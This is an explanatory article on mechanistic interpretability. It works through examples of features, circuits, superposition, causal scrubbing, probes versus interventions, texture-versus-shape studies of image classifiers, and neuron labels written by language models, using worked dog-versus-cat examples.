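# Explaining Neural Networks as Human-Readable Algorithms over Labelled Features

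## Explaining a neural network by an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network, change some of them, and observe how the output changes. One of their aims is to explain the network by an algorithm, a procedure that a person can read and carry out and whose steps match steps in the network's own computation. For a network that sorts photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, the explanation might be that it rates how dog-like the fur is, rates how dog-like the nose is, and answers "dog" when both ratings are high. Writing such an explanation is much easier than showing that it describes this particular network, because many other procedures would sort the same photographs equally well.

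### Layers, activations and weights

A photograph enters a network as a list of numbers, typically three for each pixel. A layer of units called neurons turns that list into a new list, the next layer does the same with the result, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. In a simple design, each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

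a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's come from the layer below, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every photograph, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many examples with known answers, until the scores are mostly right. Transformers, the design behind current language models, differ in that each layer adds its output to a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, and later layers take the accumulated sum as input.

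All these numbers can be inspected, but reading the weights explains little. The researcher Chris Olah points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight sets how much one activation contributes to another, so a reader has to understand the neurons before the weight makes sense. Weights in the first layer are an exception because they attach to pixels, whose meaning is clear.

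Testing a network on photographs without looking inside it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images, because their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A program's code is far shorter than a list of everything the program could do, and Olah hopes that a network's weights can likewise describe its behavior compactly.

### Recovering the source code

Programmers write source code with named variables and readable steps. A compiler translates it into binary instructions for a processor, discarding most of the names. Reverse engineers work back from the binary to something readable. Olah compares a neural network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the contents of memory. A neuron, or a combination of neurons, is then like a variable whose name the reverse engineer has to work out.

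Researchers differ over how much source code they expect to recover. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Nanda, in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), speaks of reverse engineering "at least partially". The comparison with source code is also imperfect because nobody wrote source code for the network. Nanda calls the idea that networks learn algorithms people can comprehend the field's "core hypothesis", but concedes that it is hard to falsify, because a failed attempt at interpretation may mean either that the network has no such algorithm or that the interpreter lacks skill.

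People looked inside neural networks long before anyone stated the aim this way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the effort back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton studied how networks spread a concept over several units. The programme of reading algorithms off the weights took shape in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), which drew on work at OpenAI on the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* proposed, as speculative claims, that networks consist of understandable features, that weights join these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. In a talk the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, and added that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network. Others then applied the approach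 to language models.

### Features, circuits and the means of finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature. InceptionV1, for example, has a set of neurons that each respond to curved boundaries at a different angle. More often, the feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The strength of "dog-like fur" might be 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is hard to find. Counting any function of the input as a feature would make "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", which most people feel is wrong.

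A label is a person's description of a feature, and it can be wrong. One InceptionV1 neuron responds strongly to pictures of dog heads. Olah asked whether it might instead detect snouts, or a fur texture found only on heads. To check, Olah's group had a computer adjust an image step by step until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. The resulting image contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly their proper arrangement, which favours the label "dog head" over "fur".

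A circuit is the part of a network, including its connections, that produces some behaviour. For instance, a car neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 takes input from wheel features in the lower part of its field of view and window features in the upper part. Olah and colleagues read this arrangement directly from the weights because they already had labels for the neurons at both ends.

In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. When a single feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two. The neurons replace negative values with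 zero, which removes the −0.5 readings. When two features occur together, each reads only 0.5, so superposition works well only if the features rarely coincide, as with cars and dogs. It also makes the network harder to interpret, because one neuron can have several unrelated meanings. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons with mixed meanings can also arise in other ways.

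Researchers usually try to separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. In Nanda's example, the activations for "king" are roughly the "male" feature plus the "royalty" feature. The features still need labels, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same activations can be divided into features in more than one way.

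Researchers test whether anything depends on a feature by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. When Olah's group removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

### Fur present, fur used, and a rule for fur

Suppose someone says that a classifier tells dogs from cats by fur texture and nose shape. This can mean that the network contains information about fur, so that an observer who saw only the activations could tell dog-like fur from cat-like fur. It can also mean that the network uses this information, so that changing it inside the network changes the answer for some photographs. The third possible meaning, and the only one that describes an algorithm, is that the network combines fur texture with nose shape by a rule that determines the answer for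 every combination.

The difference matters in practice. Here are three rules that such a network might follow. In the first two columns, a hidden nose counts as not dog-like.

| Photograph | "Dog" if fur and nose are both dog-like | "Dog" if either is dog-like | Nose decides; fur counts only when the nose is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog fur, dog nose | dog | dog | dog |
| Cat fur, cat nose | cat | cat | cat |
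| Dog fur, cat nose | cat | dog | cat |
| Cat fur, dog nose | cat | dog | dog |
| Dog fur, nose hidden | cat | dog | dog |
| Cat fur, nose hidden | cat | cat | cat |

The rules agree on ordinary photographs in which the nose is visible. Under each rule, changing the fur changes the answer for at least one photograph, so showing that the network uses fur does not establish which rule it follows. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. They separate information that a network represents from information it uses, and then separate whether a part matters from what role it plays and how the roles fit together.

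Networks can also follow unexpected rules. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads using separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over three layers. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds when either is active. A list of the features involved would not reveal this rule, because the network could have used the same eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

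### Why heat maps and probes do not give the rule

A heat map colours each pixel of a photograph by its estimated influence on the answer. The estimate is often how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. If the map highlights the fur and the nose, it is compatible with every rule in the table, because it marks influential regions without showing how the network combines them.

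An explanation may not show what the network has learned to use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. For some networks, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, which made it a clue. For others, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal and carried no information. The rest trained without watermarks. The networks that had the clue used it, because the chance that they scored a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark appeared equally often on both animals in the test pictures.

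A map of what a network has learned should therefore highlight the watermark far more strongly in those networks than in the others. Five popular methods highlighted it in all of them. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance assigned to that region, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network. However, the watermark did affect even the networks trained without watermarks, whose score dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had it. A map may therefore be right that certain pixels influence the output for a given picture, but still mislead anyone who takes it as a record of what the network learned.

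Probes look inside the network, which seems more promising. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations to predict some property, such as dog-like fur. If it succeeds on new photographs, the information is present. But the probe is a new reader with weights of its own, and the rest of the network may read a different direction or none. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions. The remedy it gives is to intervene. If h is the list of activations and h_c the part of it along the candidate direction, the test is whether

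P(y | do(h_c := h′)) ≠ P(y),

that is, whether setting this part to some other value h′ changes the distribution of the output y.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on a network that counts black shapes in a picture. The network divides the picture into patches, keeps a list of activations for each patch, and collects evidence for its answer in one extra list. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those of the same patch from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on these patches, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the last layers the network no longer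 passes information from the patches to the list that holds its answer. One network and 20 pairs of synthetic pictures cannot show how often probe results are misleading, but this case is enough to show that a network does not always use the information a probe can read from its activations.

If swapping a feature changes the answer, the network uses that feature, but the swap doesn't show which rule the network follows. Interchange interventions, a stricter kind of swap, compare the network's response with that of a proposed algorithm. Even much more detailed work can leave the rule unknown. An attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of a network influence which others on a given input, would have an arrow from "fur" to "dog" under all three rules in the table. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that explaining such a graph is different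 from explaining the computation. In their view, the field has learned a good deal about what networks represent but rather little about how weights and neurons compute with those representations.

### What the algorithm is and where it runs

Explaining a neural network by an algorithm requires stating both the algorithm and which parts of the network carry out its steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "what" and the "where". The paper's example is a network that recognises rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part applies a logical AND to confirm that there are four right angles.

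An explanation is a pair (S, τ). S is the circuit, which must contain at least one path from input to output. τ is a set of translations from activations to values, one for each variable of the algorithm. For the dog-and-cat network, one translation might be "fur is dog-like" when the activation along a certain direction exceeds 0.5, and "fur is cat-like" otherwise. The translations must also be consistent with the computation. Translating the activations for fur and nose and then applying the algorithm's rule must give the same value as letting the network compute its next activations and translating those.

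An explanation needs both an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out. If those parts aren't identified, the algorithm describes any classifier that gives the same answers. A circuit identifies the components involved, but researchers still have to work out what each one computes. Some researchers isolate a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, while others propose an algorithm and search the network for a place where it could run.

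Olah and colleagues worked out how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from lines and simpler curves. They then wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained weights. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. The trained network also has many smaller weights leading into its curve detectors, which the group could not explain.

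## Writing the explanation down

"The network tells dogs from cats by fur and nose" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which rule combines the two features, which activations represent them, or whether it explains the network's answer or the score behind that answer. A network small enough to check by hand shows why an explanation has to specify all three.

### A worked network

Suppose a network has already reduced each photograph to two activations, t for fur texture and n for nose shape. Each is 0 when the feature is cat-like and 1 when it is dog-like. The network then computes

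score = 0.8t + 0.4n − 0.6

and answers "dog" if the score is above zero and "cat" otherwise. In a set of 1,000 photographs, nearly all the animals have fur and a nose that match. A researcher proposes that the network answers "dog" only if both features are dog-like.

| Fur t | Nose n | Photographs | Score | Network's answer | "Dog only if both are dog-like" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 490 | −0.6 | cat | cat |
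| 1 | 1 | 490 | 0.6 | dog | dog |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | dog | cat |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | −0.2 | cat | cat |

The proposed rule is false, because the network answers "dog" for dog fur with a cat nose. It still matches the network on 490 + 490 + 10 = 990 of the 1,000 photographs. Someone who compared the two on 100 photographs drawn at random would have about a one in three chance of seeing no disagreement. The rule "dog if either is dog-like" also matches on 990, and "the nose decides" matches on 980. Only "the fur decides" matches on all 1,000. All four rules give the same answers on the 980 ordinary photographs, so only the other 20 can distinguish them.

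The answer depends only on the fur, even though the nose has a weight of 0.4. A dog-like nose raises the score, for instance from 0.2 to 0.6 when the fur is dog-like, but it never moves the score across zero. The network therefore "uses the nose" to compute the score, but the nose doesn't change the answer.

### The network, the interpretation and the link between them

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a standard form for such explanations. The researcher first chooses a set of inputs and a behaviour to explain, such as the network's answer or the size of its errors, and then writes the hypothesis as a triple (G, I, c).

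G is the network's computational graph. Its nodes are computations, and its arrows show which results feed into which. I is the interpretation graph, which has the same format but consists of steps a person can understand. The correspondence c assigns a node of G to every node of I. Two nodes of I may not share a node of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the corresponding nodes. For the false rule above, the triple is:

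- G: photograph → t; photograph → n; (t, n) → s = 0.8t + 0.4n − 0.6; s → answer
- I: photograph → F ("is the fur dog-like?"); photograph → N ("is the nose dog-like?"); (F, N) → B ("are both?"); B → answer
- c: F ↦ t, N ↦ n, B ↦ s, with photograph and answer matched to themselves

The rule described in I is the one the network supposedly follows, and it need not be a good rule for telling dogs from cats. If the rule misclassifies an animal, the hypothesis implies that the network does too.

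The correspondence pairs up nodes but gives no formula for translating an activation into a value, whereas the definition by Méloux and colleagues makes a translation for each variable part of the explanation. Redwood's version relies on grouping instead. If two photographs give the same value of B, the network's s should be interchangeable between them. This claim is weaker than a translation, and Redwood Research accepts that it cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

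In a real network, fur is more likely to be a direction in a long list of activations than a node of its own. The researcher can then redraw G by splitting the list into two nodes, one for the part along the fur direction and one for the remainder, and adding them together. The new graph computes exactly what the original did, and c can link F to the fur part alone. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, allows any redrawing that leaves the output unchanged on every input. It also describes this freedom as one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. Two graphs can give the same output on every input but describe different steps, in which case it is unclear which graph the hypothesis is about.

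### What a hypothesis forbids

A triple has consequences that its author may not have thought of. Redwood Research illustrates them with a network that receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B represents whether the second does, and D represents whether at least one of them does. Another activation, C, has no counterpart in the interpretation. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, running the network on one of these inputs with A's activation copied from the other should not change its behaviour. Nor should copying C's activation from any other input. If the behaviour does change under any of these replacements, that counts against the hypothesis.

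For the worked network, the "both" rule puts the 510 photographs with at least one cat-like feature into one group. It implies that swapping scores within the group never changes the answer, which is false because ten of the photographs have a score of 0.2 and the rest have negative scores. The "fur decides" hypothesis has a smaller graph, photograph → F → answer, in which nothing corresponds to n. It correctly implies that replacing n with its value from any other photograph would not change the answer. The same hypothesis would be false if it had to explain the score instead of the answer.

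At the other extreme is an interpretation with a single step that takes in the whole photograph and outputs the network's answer. It has no intermediate values, so it doesn't describe t, n or s, and changing any one of them could not refute it. Chan and colleagues compare a one-node interpretation with a three-node interpretation of the same function. The two give identical outputs, but the three-node interpretation also requires three activations in the network to have specific roles, and any of them might not have the role it requires.

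Redwood measured the downside of this detail in a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the string. The broadest claim was that two heads checked that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and began with an opening one, while a third checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. Two further claims specified how the heads obtained this information. Under one of them, the pair that checked the count read it from the first position, where an earlier head had recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.

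Redwood then made the permitted replacements at random, many at a time, and measured how much of the network's performance remained. The intact network scores 100 per cent, and shuffling the correct answers among the strings gives a score of 0 per cent. The broad claim scored 88 per cent with the details for the pair of heads added, 84 per cent with those for the remaining head, and 72 per cent with both. In that last test, a single run could mix activations from as many as 51 different strings. Redwood concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong, either missing some pathways or misidentifying some features.

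The explanation that scored 72 per cent is not obviously worse than the one that scored 88, because it gives more detail about the network. Chan and colleagues prefer the more specific of two explanations, other things being equal, but leave open how to measure specificity. Without such a measure, a score means little unless it is reported with the hypothesis that was tested.

The choice of inputs limits which replacements a hypothesis can rule out. If the 20 unusual photographs were left out, F and N would sort the remaining 980 into the same two groups. "The fur decides" and "the nose decides" would then permit the same replacements, and no test of this kind could distinguish them. Redwood acknowledges the general problem that its method will not reveal the mistake if a researcher confuses a detector of one property with a detector of another that always accompanies it.

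### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers arrive at a hypothesis by two main routes, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, the researcher looks for a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and only then works out what it computes. Researchers usually judge such a circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. In the worked network, deleting the connection from n leaves 0.8t − 0.6, which gives the same answer as the full network on every photograph, so the circuit error is 0. Deleting the connection from t leaves 0.4n − 0.6, which is never above zero, so the answer is always "cat" and the circuit error is 0.5. The researcher would therefore keep the path from t and discard the path from n, but would still have to find out that t stands for fur.

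Software now does much of the work of locating a circuit's parts, but interpreting them is still largely manual. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tried having language models do the interpreting. They used 84 small transformers built to follow programs in RASP, a language for describing transformer computations, so they knew the circuits in advance. For each component, an agent examined the activations, proposed a role, wrote code for an intervention to test the proposal, and started again if the test refuted it.

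The best of four models assigned 79 per cent of components to the correct role from a list of five broad roles, and the best at describing whole tasks got 83 per cent right. The models were worse at describing what each component did, and none averaged above 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models' first guesses usually fitted what they had observed. They failed more often at later steps, where they wrote incomplete test plans or code that did not run. These circuits had about two components on average, so the percentages may overstate the models' ability. However, on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8B, the best agent explained eight components correctly.

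The what-then-where route starts with an algorithm and searches the network for activations that behave like its variables. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applies this route to Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The network represents the months in a circle, like hours on a clock face, which suggests that it counts round the circle and never goes above twelve. It could also add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answer to every question, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses.

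The two accounts differ in their intermediate steps. Under ordinary addition, the network at some point holds 3 for one question and 15 for another, even though the answer to both is March. Counting round the circle never produces a 15. Feucht and colleagues located the part of the activations that carries the result, about halfway through the network, and copied it from month questions into plain sums such as "a + b =". The network then gave the predicted total, such as 14, in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting those where it gave the total plus 100. It never responded with a month, and it distinguished 3 from 15. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, led the network to answer "February". Ordinary addition fits these results far better than counting round the circle, though it leaves many of the individual interventions unexplained.

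In this case the researchers' candidates included the right algorithm. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic method for choosing candidates, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong ones can miss the structure that is there. If Feucht and colleagues had tried only the circle, they would have learned little beyond the fact that it failed. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) may offer a way round this, since it proves that an existing algorithm can recover the simpler causal model from the system itself. The proof covers systems in which many low-level parts do similar work, and the high-level variables recovered would still need labels.

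Both routes can produce the same kinds of evidence. A researcher who starts with a circuit can still test the finished algorithm with swaps, and one who starts with an algorithm also learns where the network implements it. Geiger (2025) describes circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and the search for a proposed algorithm all in terms of causal abstraction, the relation in which a simpler causal model responds to interventions the same way the detailed system does.

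### Graphs, pseudocode, equations and weights

The same explanation can be written in several forms, and the form affects what a reader can check. A causal graph shows what depends on what, but can leave out how. One of Chan and colleagues' examples specifies which paths through a language model matter, but not what the model computes along them. A graph with arrows from F and N to the answer would fit both "dog only if both are dog-like" and "dog if either is dog-like". To distinguish them, the author has to write a rule at each node, as in Redwood's I.

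Pseudocode makes the rule plain:

if the fur is dog-like, answer "dog"; otherwise, answer "cat"

Anyone can follow this pseudocode and predict the answer for all 1,000 photographs. But it doesn't show where in the network the computation happens, and it covers only fur that is clearly one type or the other. The equation 0.8t + 0.4n − 0.6 > 0 is harder to read but also covers intermediate values. If an unusual animal produced a fur activation of 0.5, the score would be −0.2 with a cat-like nose and 0.2 with a dog-like one, so the nose would determine the answer and the pseudocode would no longer work.

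Some networks are better suited to forms of explanation other than a diagram of parts. Barez and colleagues recall that in the 1990s Giles, Omlin and others described recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, as finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is a list of states with a rule for moving between them as each item arrives, so it describes step-by-step processing of a sequence more naturally than a diagram does.

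The most demanding way to write down an explanation is to choose a network's weights by hand. No step can be left vague, because the network has to run. But a working copy only shows that the described mechanism can produce the behaviour. For example, a copy of the network in the worked example with weights of 1 for fur and 0 for the nose, and a constant of −0.5, gives the same answer as the original on all 1,000 photographs, but its scores are wrong on every one. They are 0.5 or −0.5, while the original's are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 or −0.6.

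### Dog heads and curves in InceptionV1

Two explanations of the image classifier InceptionV1, from 2020 and 2021, show how far researchers got with these forms before the tests above existed. Olah and colleagues presented the dog-head detector as a diagram of labelled neurons. The detector joins the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, a rule they called "unioning over cases". They read the rule from the weights, and it held up in some detail. For example, neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side.

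The diagram was incomplete because, as Olah and colleagues noted, some parts of a head also influence the later detectors without passing through the left and right pathways. Leaving those paths out of a triple would amount to claiming that they do not matter. The rule was not fully settled either. The two pathways inhibit each other, so the circuit behaves partly like an XOR, which responds when exactly one of its inputs is present. A union and an XOR differ only when both inputs are present, so ordinary pictures of one dog facing one way barely distinguish them.

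Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. As of 2020, that test was planned for the dog-head circuit but had not been run.

Researchers went further with the curve detectors by turning their explanation into weights. Each of the ten detectors adds evidence from simpler curve detectors that lie along its own curve and point the same way, and subtracts evidence from those that point the opposite way. The ten neurons follow the same rule at different rotations, so a single description covers them all. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah estimated that such symmetry simplifies the circuit, which has around 50,000 parameters, about fiftyfold.

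*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the handmade detectors on artificial curves and found that they approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and angles. The written rule is therefore enough to detect clean curves. According to Shah, though, the handmade detectors handled colours and textures less well than the trained ones, so the trained neurons do something the rule leaves out.

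Chan and colleagues later suggested a way to test whether such a gap matters. The researcher writes each natural activation as the handmade prediction plus a remainder, then replaces the remainder with the one from another image. If the network performs as well as before, the remainder held no information that the behaviour depends on. For the curve detectors, the remainder would include the handling of colour and texture.

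## Checking what each feature represents

The rule for the worked network, "if the fur is dog-like, answer 'dog'", is correct only if t measures fur texture. This is true by stipulation in the example, but in a trained network, a researcher has to find out what an activation represents. If t tracked the lawn behind the animal instead, the rule would be false even though the weights and the answers would be the same.

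*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction between vehicle and content from philosophers who study representation. The vehicle is the neuron or direction that carries the information, and the content is the property in the world that it stands for. Researchers use "feature" for both. A label pairs a vehicle with a content, and it can be wrong because someone misidentified the content or because the vehicle has no single content.

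### A feature that tracks grass

Researchers usually begin with the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. If the top 20 photographs show dogs with shaggy coats, "dog-like fur" is a natural label. Researchers chose the label to fit those photographs, so they need new ones to test it. They predict from the label alone which new photographs will activate the feature, then compare the predictions with the actual activations.

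After choosing a threshold above which the feature counts as active, the researcher can calculate two shares:

precision = (photographs that activate the feature and fit the label) / (all photographs that activate the feature)

recall = (photographs that activate the feature and fit the label) / (all photographs that fit the label)

A label that is too broad has low recall. If a feature responds to dog fur, the label "animal" fits every photograph that activates it, so precision is 100 per cent, but most animals don't activate the feature. A label that is too narrow, such as "poodle fur", has low precision.

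Now suppose that the feature labelled "dog-like fur" in fact tracks grass, which appears in 90 per cent of dog photographs and 10 per cent of cat photographs. All the other photographs were taken indoors. In a balanced set of 1,000, the results are:

| Photographs | Number | Fits "dog-like fur" | Feature active | Label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | 450 | yes | yes | yes |
| Dogs indoors | 50 | yes | no | no |
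| Cats on grass | 50 | no | yes | no |
| Cats indoors | 450 | no | no | yes |

The label is right on 900 of the 1,000 photographs, and its precision and recall are both 450/500, or 90 per cent. Examining the strongest activations would not expose the mistake either. If the top 20 were a random draw from the photographs with grass, 18 would show dogs on average, and there would be a 12 per cent chance that all 20 did.

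If the label is wrong, some photographs that fit it should leave the feature inactive, and some that don't fit it should activate the feature. The researcher needs both kinds to find the mistake. In this example they are the dogs indoors and the cats on grass, and the label is wrong about all of them. In a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, its accuracy, precision and recall all drop to 50 per cent, while the label "grass" scores 100 per cent.

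Someone first has to think of grass as a possible explanation. The errors in the ordinary set can suggest it, because every cat that activates the feature is on grass and every dog that fails to activate it is indoors. An image optimised to activate the feature, like the one Olah's group made for the dog-head neuron, might also help by showing grass instead of the fur the label suggests.

Precision also depends on the mix of test photographs. With 100 dogs and 900 cats, 90 of each would be on grass, so the same feature's precision would fall to 50 per cent while its recall stayed at 90 per cent. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test set.

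### Images with conflicting cues

The best-known use of this strategy tested whole networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as most researchers then assumed, or by texture. Shape and texture normally occur together, as dogs and grass do in the example, so the group separated them with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. A cat repainted with elephant skin is a cue-conflict image, because its shape and texture indicate different answers.

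The group made 1,280 of these images, 80 for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The source pictures were objects on white backgrounds and close-ups of textures, and all four networks under test had classified every one correctly. A network that answered "elephant" had therefore recognised the cat in the original picture. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category, under instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

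People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of the answers that matched one of the two cues. The networks chose it far less often: AlexNet 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) 31.2 per cent, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

They then trained a ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the original textures replaced by the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Its share of shape answers on the cue-conflict images was 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. The preference for texture therefore came largely from training pictures in which texture was a reliable clue, and was not built into the network's design.

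*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original conclusion, partly because the repainted images carried over more than texture, including colour and parts of outlines. Style transfer also covered the background, so the texture cue took up more of the picture than the shape cue. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

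They also object to forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues, because it may follow the more conspicuous one and still depend mainly on the other in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as ears and wheels. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

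| | Texture reduced | Colour removed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 100 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 92 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 95 | 94 | 62 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the comparison between texture and shape is uneven, because the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape, according to the group's own measurements at nearly the same settings. The gap between 80 and 28 must therefore partly reflect how much of each cue was removed. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds block edges, which may disturb a network for reasons other than the loss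 of shape.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics, including a picture packed with bottles, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of parts as local shape. A network that responds to many small bottle outlines would be using texture by the first definition and local shape by the second. In both experiments, the ordinary ResNet-50 depends heavily on local information, which is a safer description than either paper's title.

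The features a network relies on also vary with its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that the same type of network depended more on texture when trained on satellite images, and that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. A label that works for a classifier of everyday objects may not work for a classifier in another field.

Experiments of this kind can rule out explanations. If a network classifies a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin as an elephant, it doesn't classify by outline alone. Williams and colleagues argue that edge cases and patterns of failure can narrow down the algorithms a network might be following. But we can't tell from these classifications which activations represent shape or texture. A network that represents only texture could classify every cue-conflict image the same way as a network that represents both but gives texture more weight.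 Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that the deeper layers of image classifiers contain shape information that the networks don't consistently use.

The researcher can test one feature's label by showing the network the same sort of images and recording that feature's activation instead of the network's answer. A feature for dog-like fur should be active for a cat with a dog's coat and inactive for a dog with elephant skin. The repainting should stop at the animal's outline, because fur in the background would make the result hard to interpret.

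### Labels written by language models

A language model has too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers now have other language models do it. They give one model passages that activate a neuron, and it writes a description of the neuron. They give a second model only that description, and it predicts how the neuron will respond to new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores.

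*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports some of the strongest results so far. AI agents experimented on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. In one test, a judge model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, and it was right 95 per cent of the time.

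A label that is too broad can still do well on that score, because random passages contain few near misses. If a neuron responds to football but is labelled "sport", the label would still separate the football passages from most random ones, which mention no sport at all. Testing the label on passages about tennis and swimming would expose the problem.

In another test, Tigges and colleagues had a judge estimate the strength of each activation from the neuron's description. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting back the estimated activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. This is better evidence than the detection score, because a vague label would rarely give the right strength at the right word, but it applies only to strong activations. The group found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the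 top and bottom 3 per cent of their range, and that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken.

The agents could also write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This shows that some text fitting the label activates the neuron, but it doesn't show what else does.

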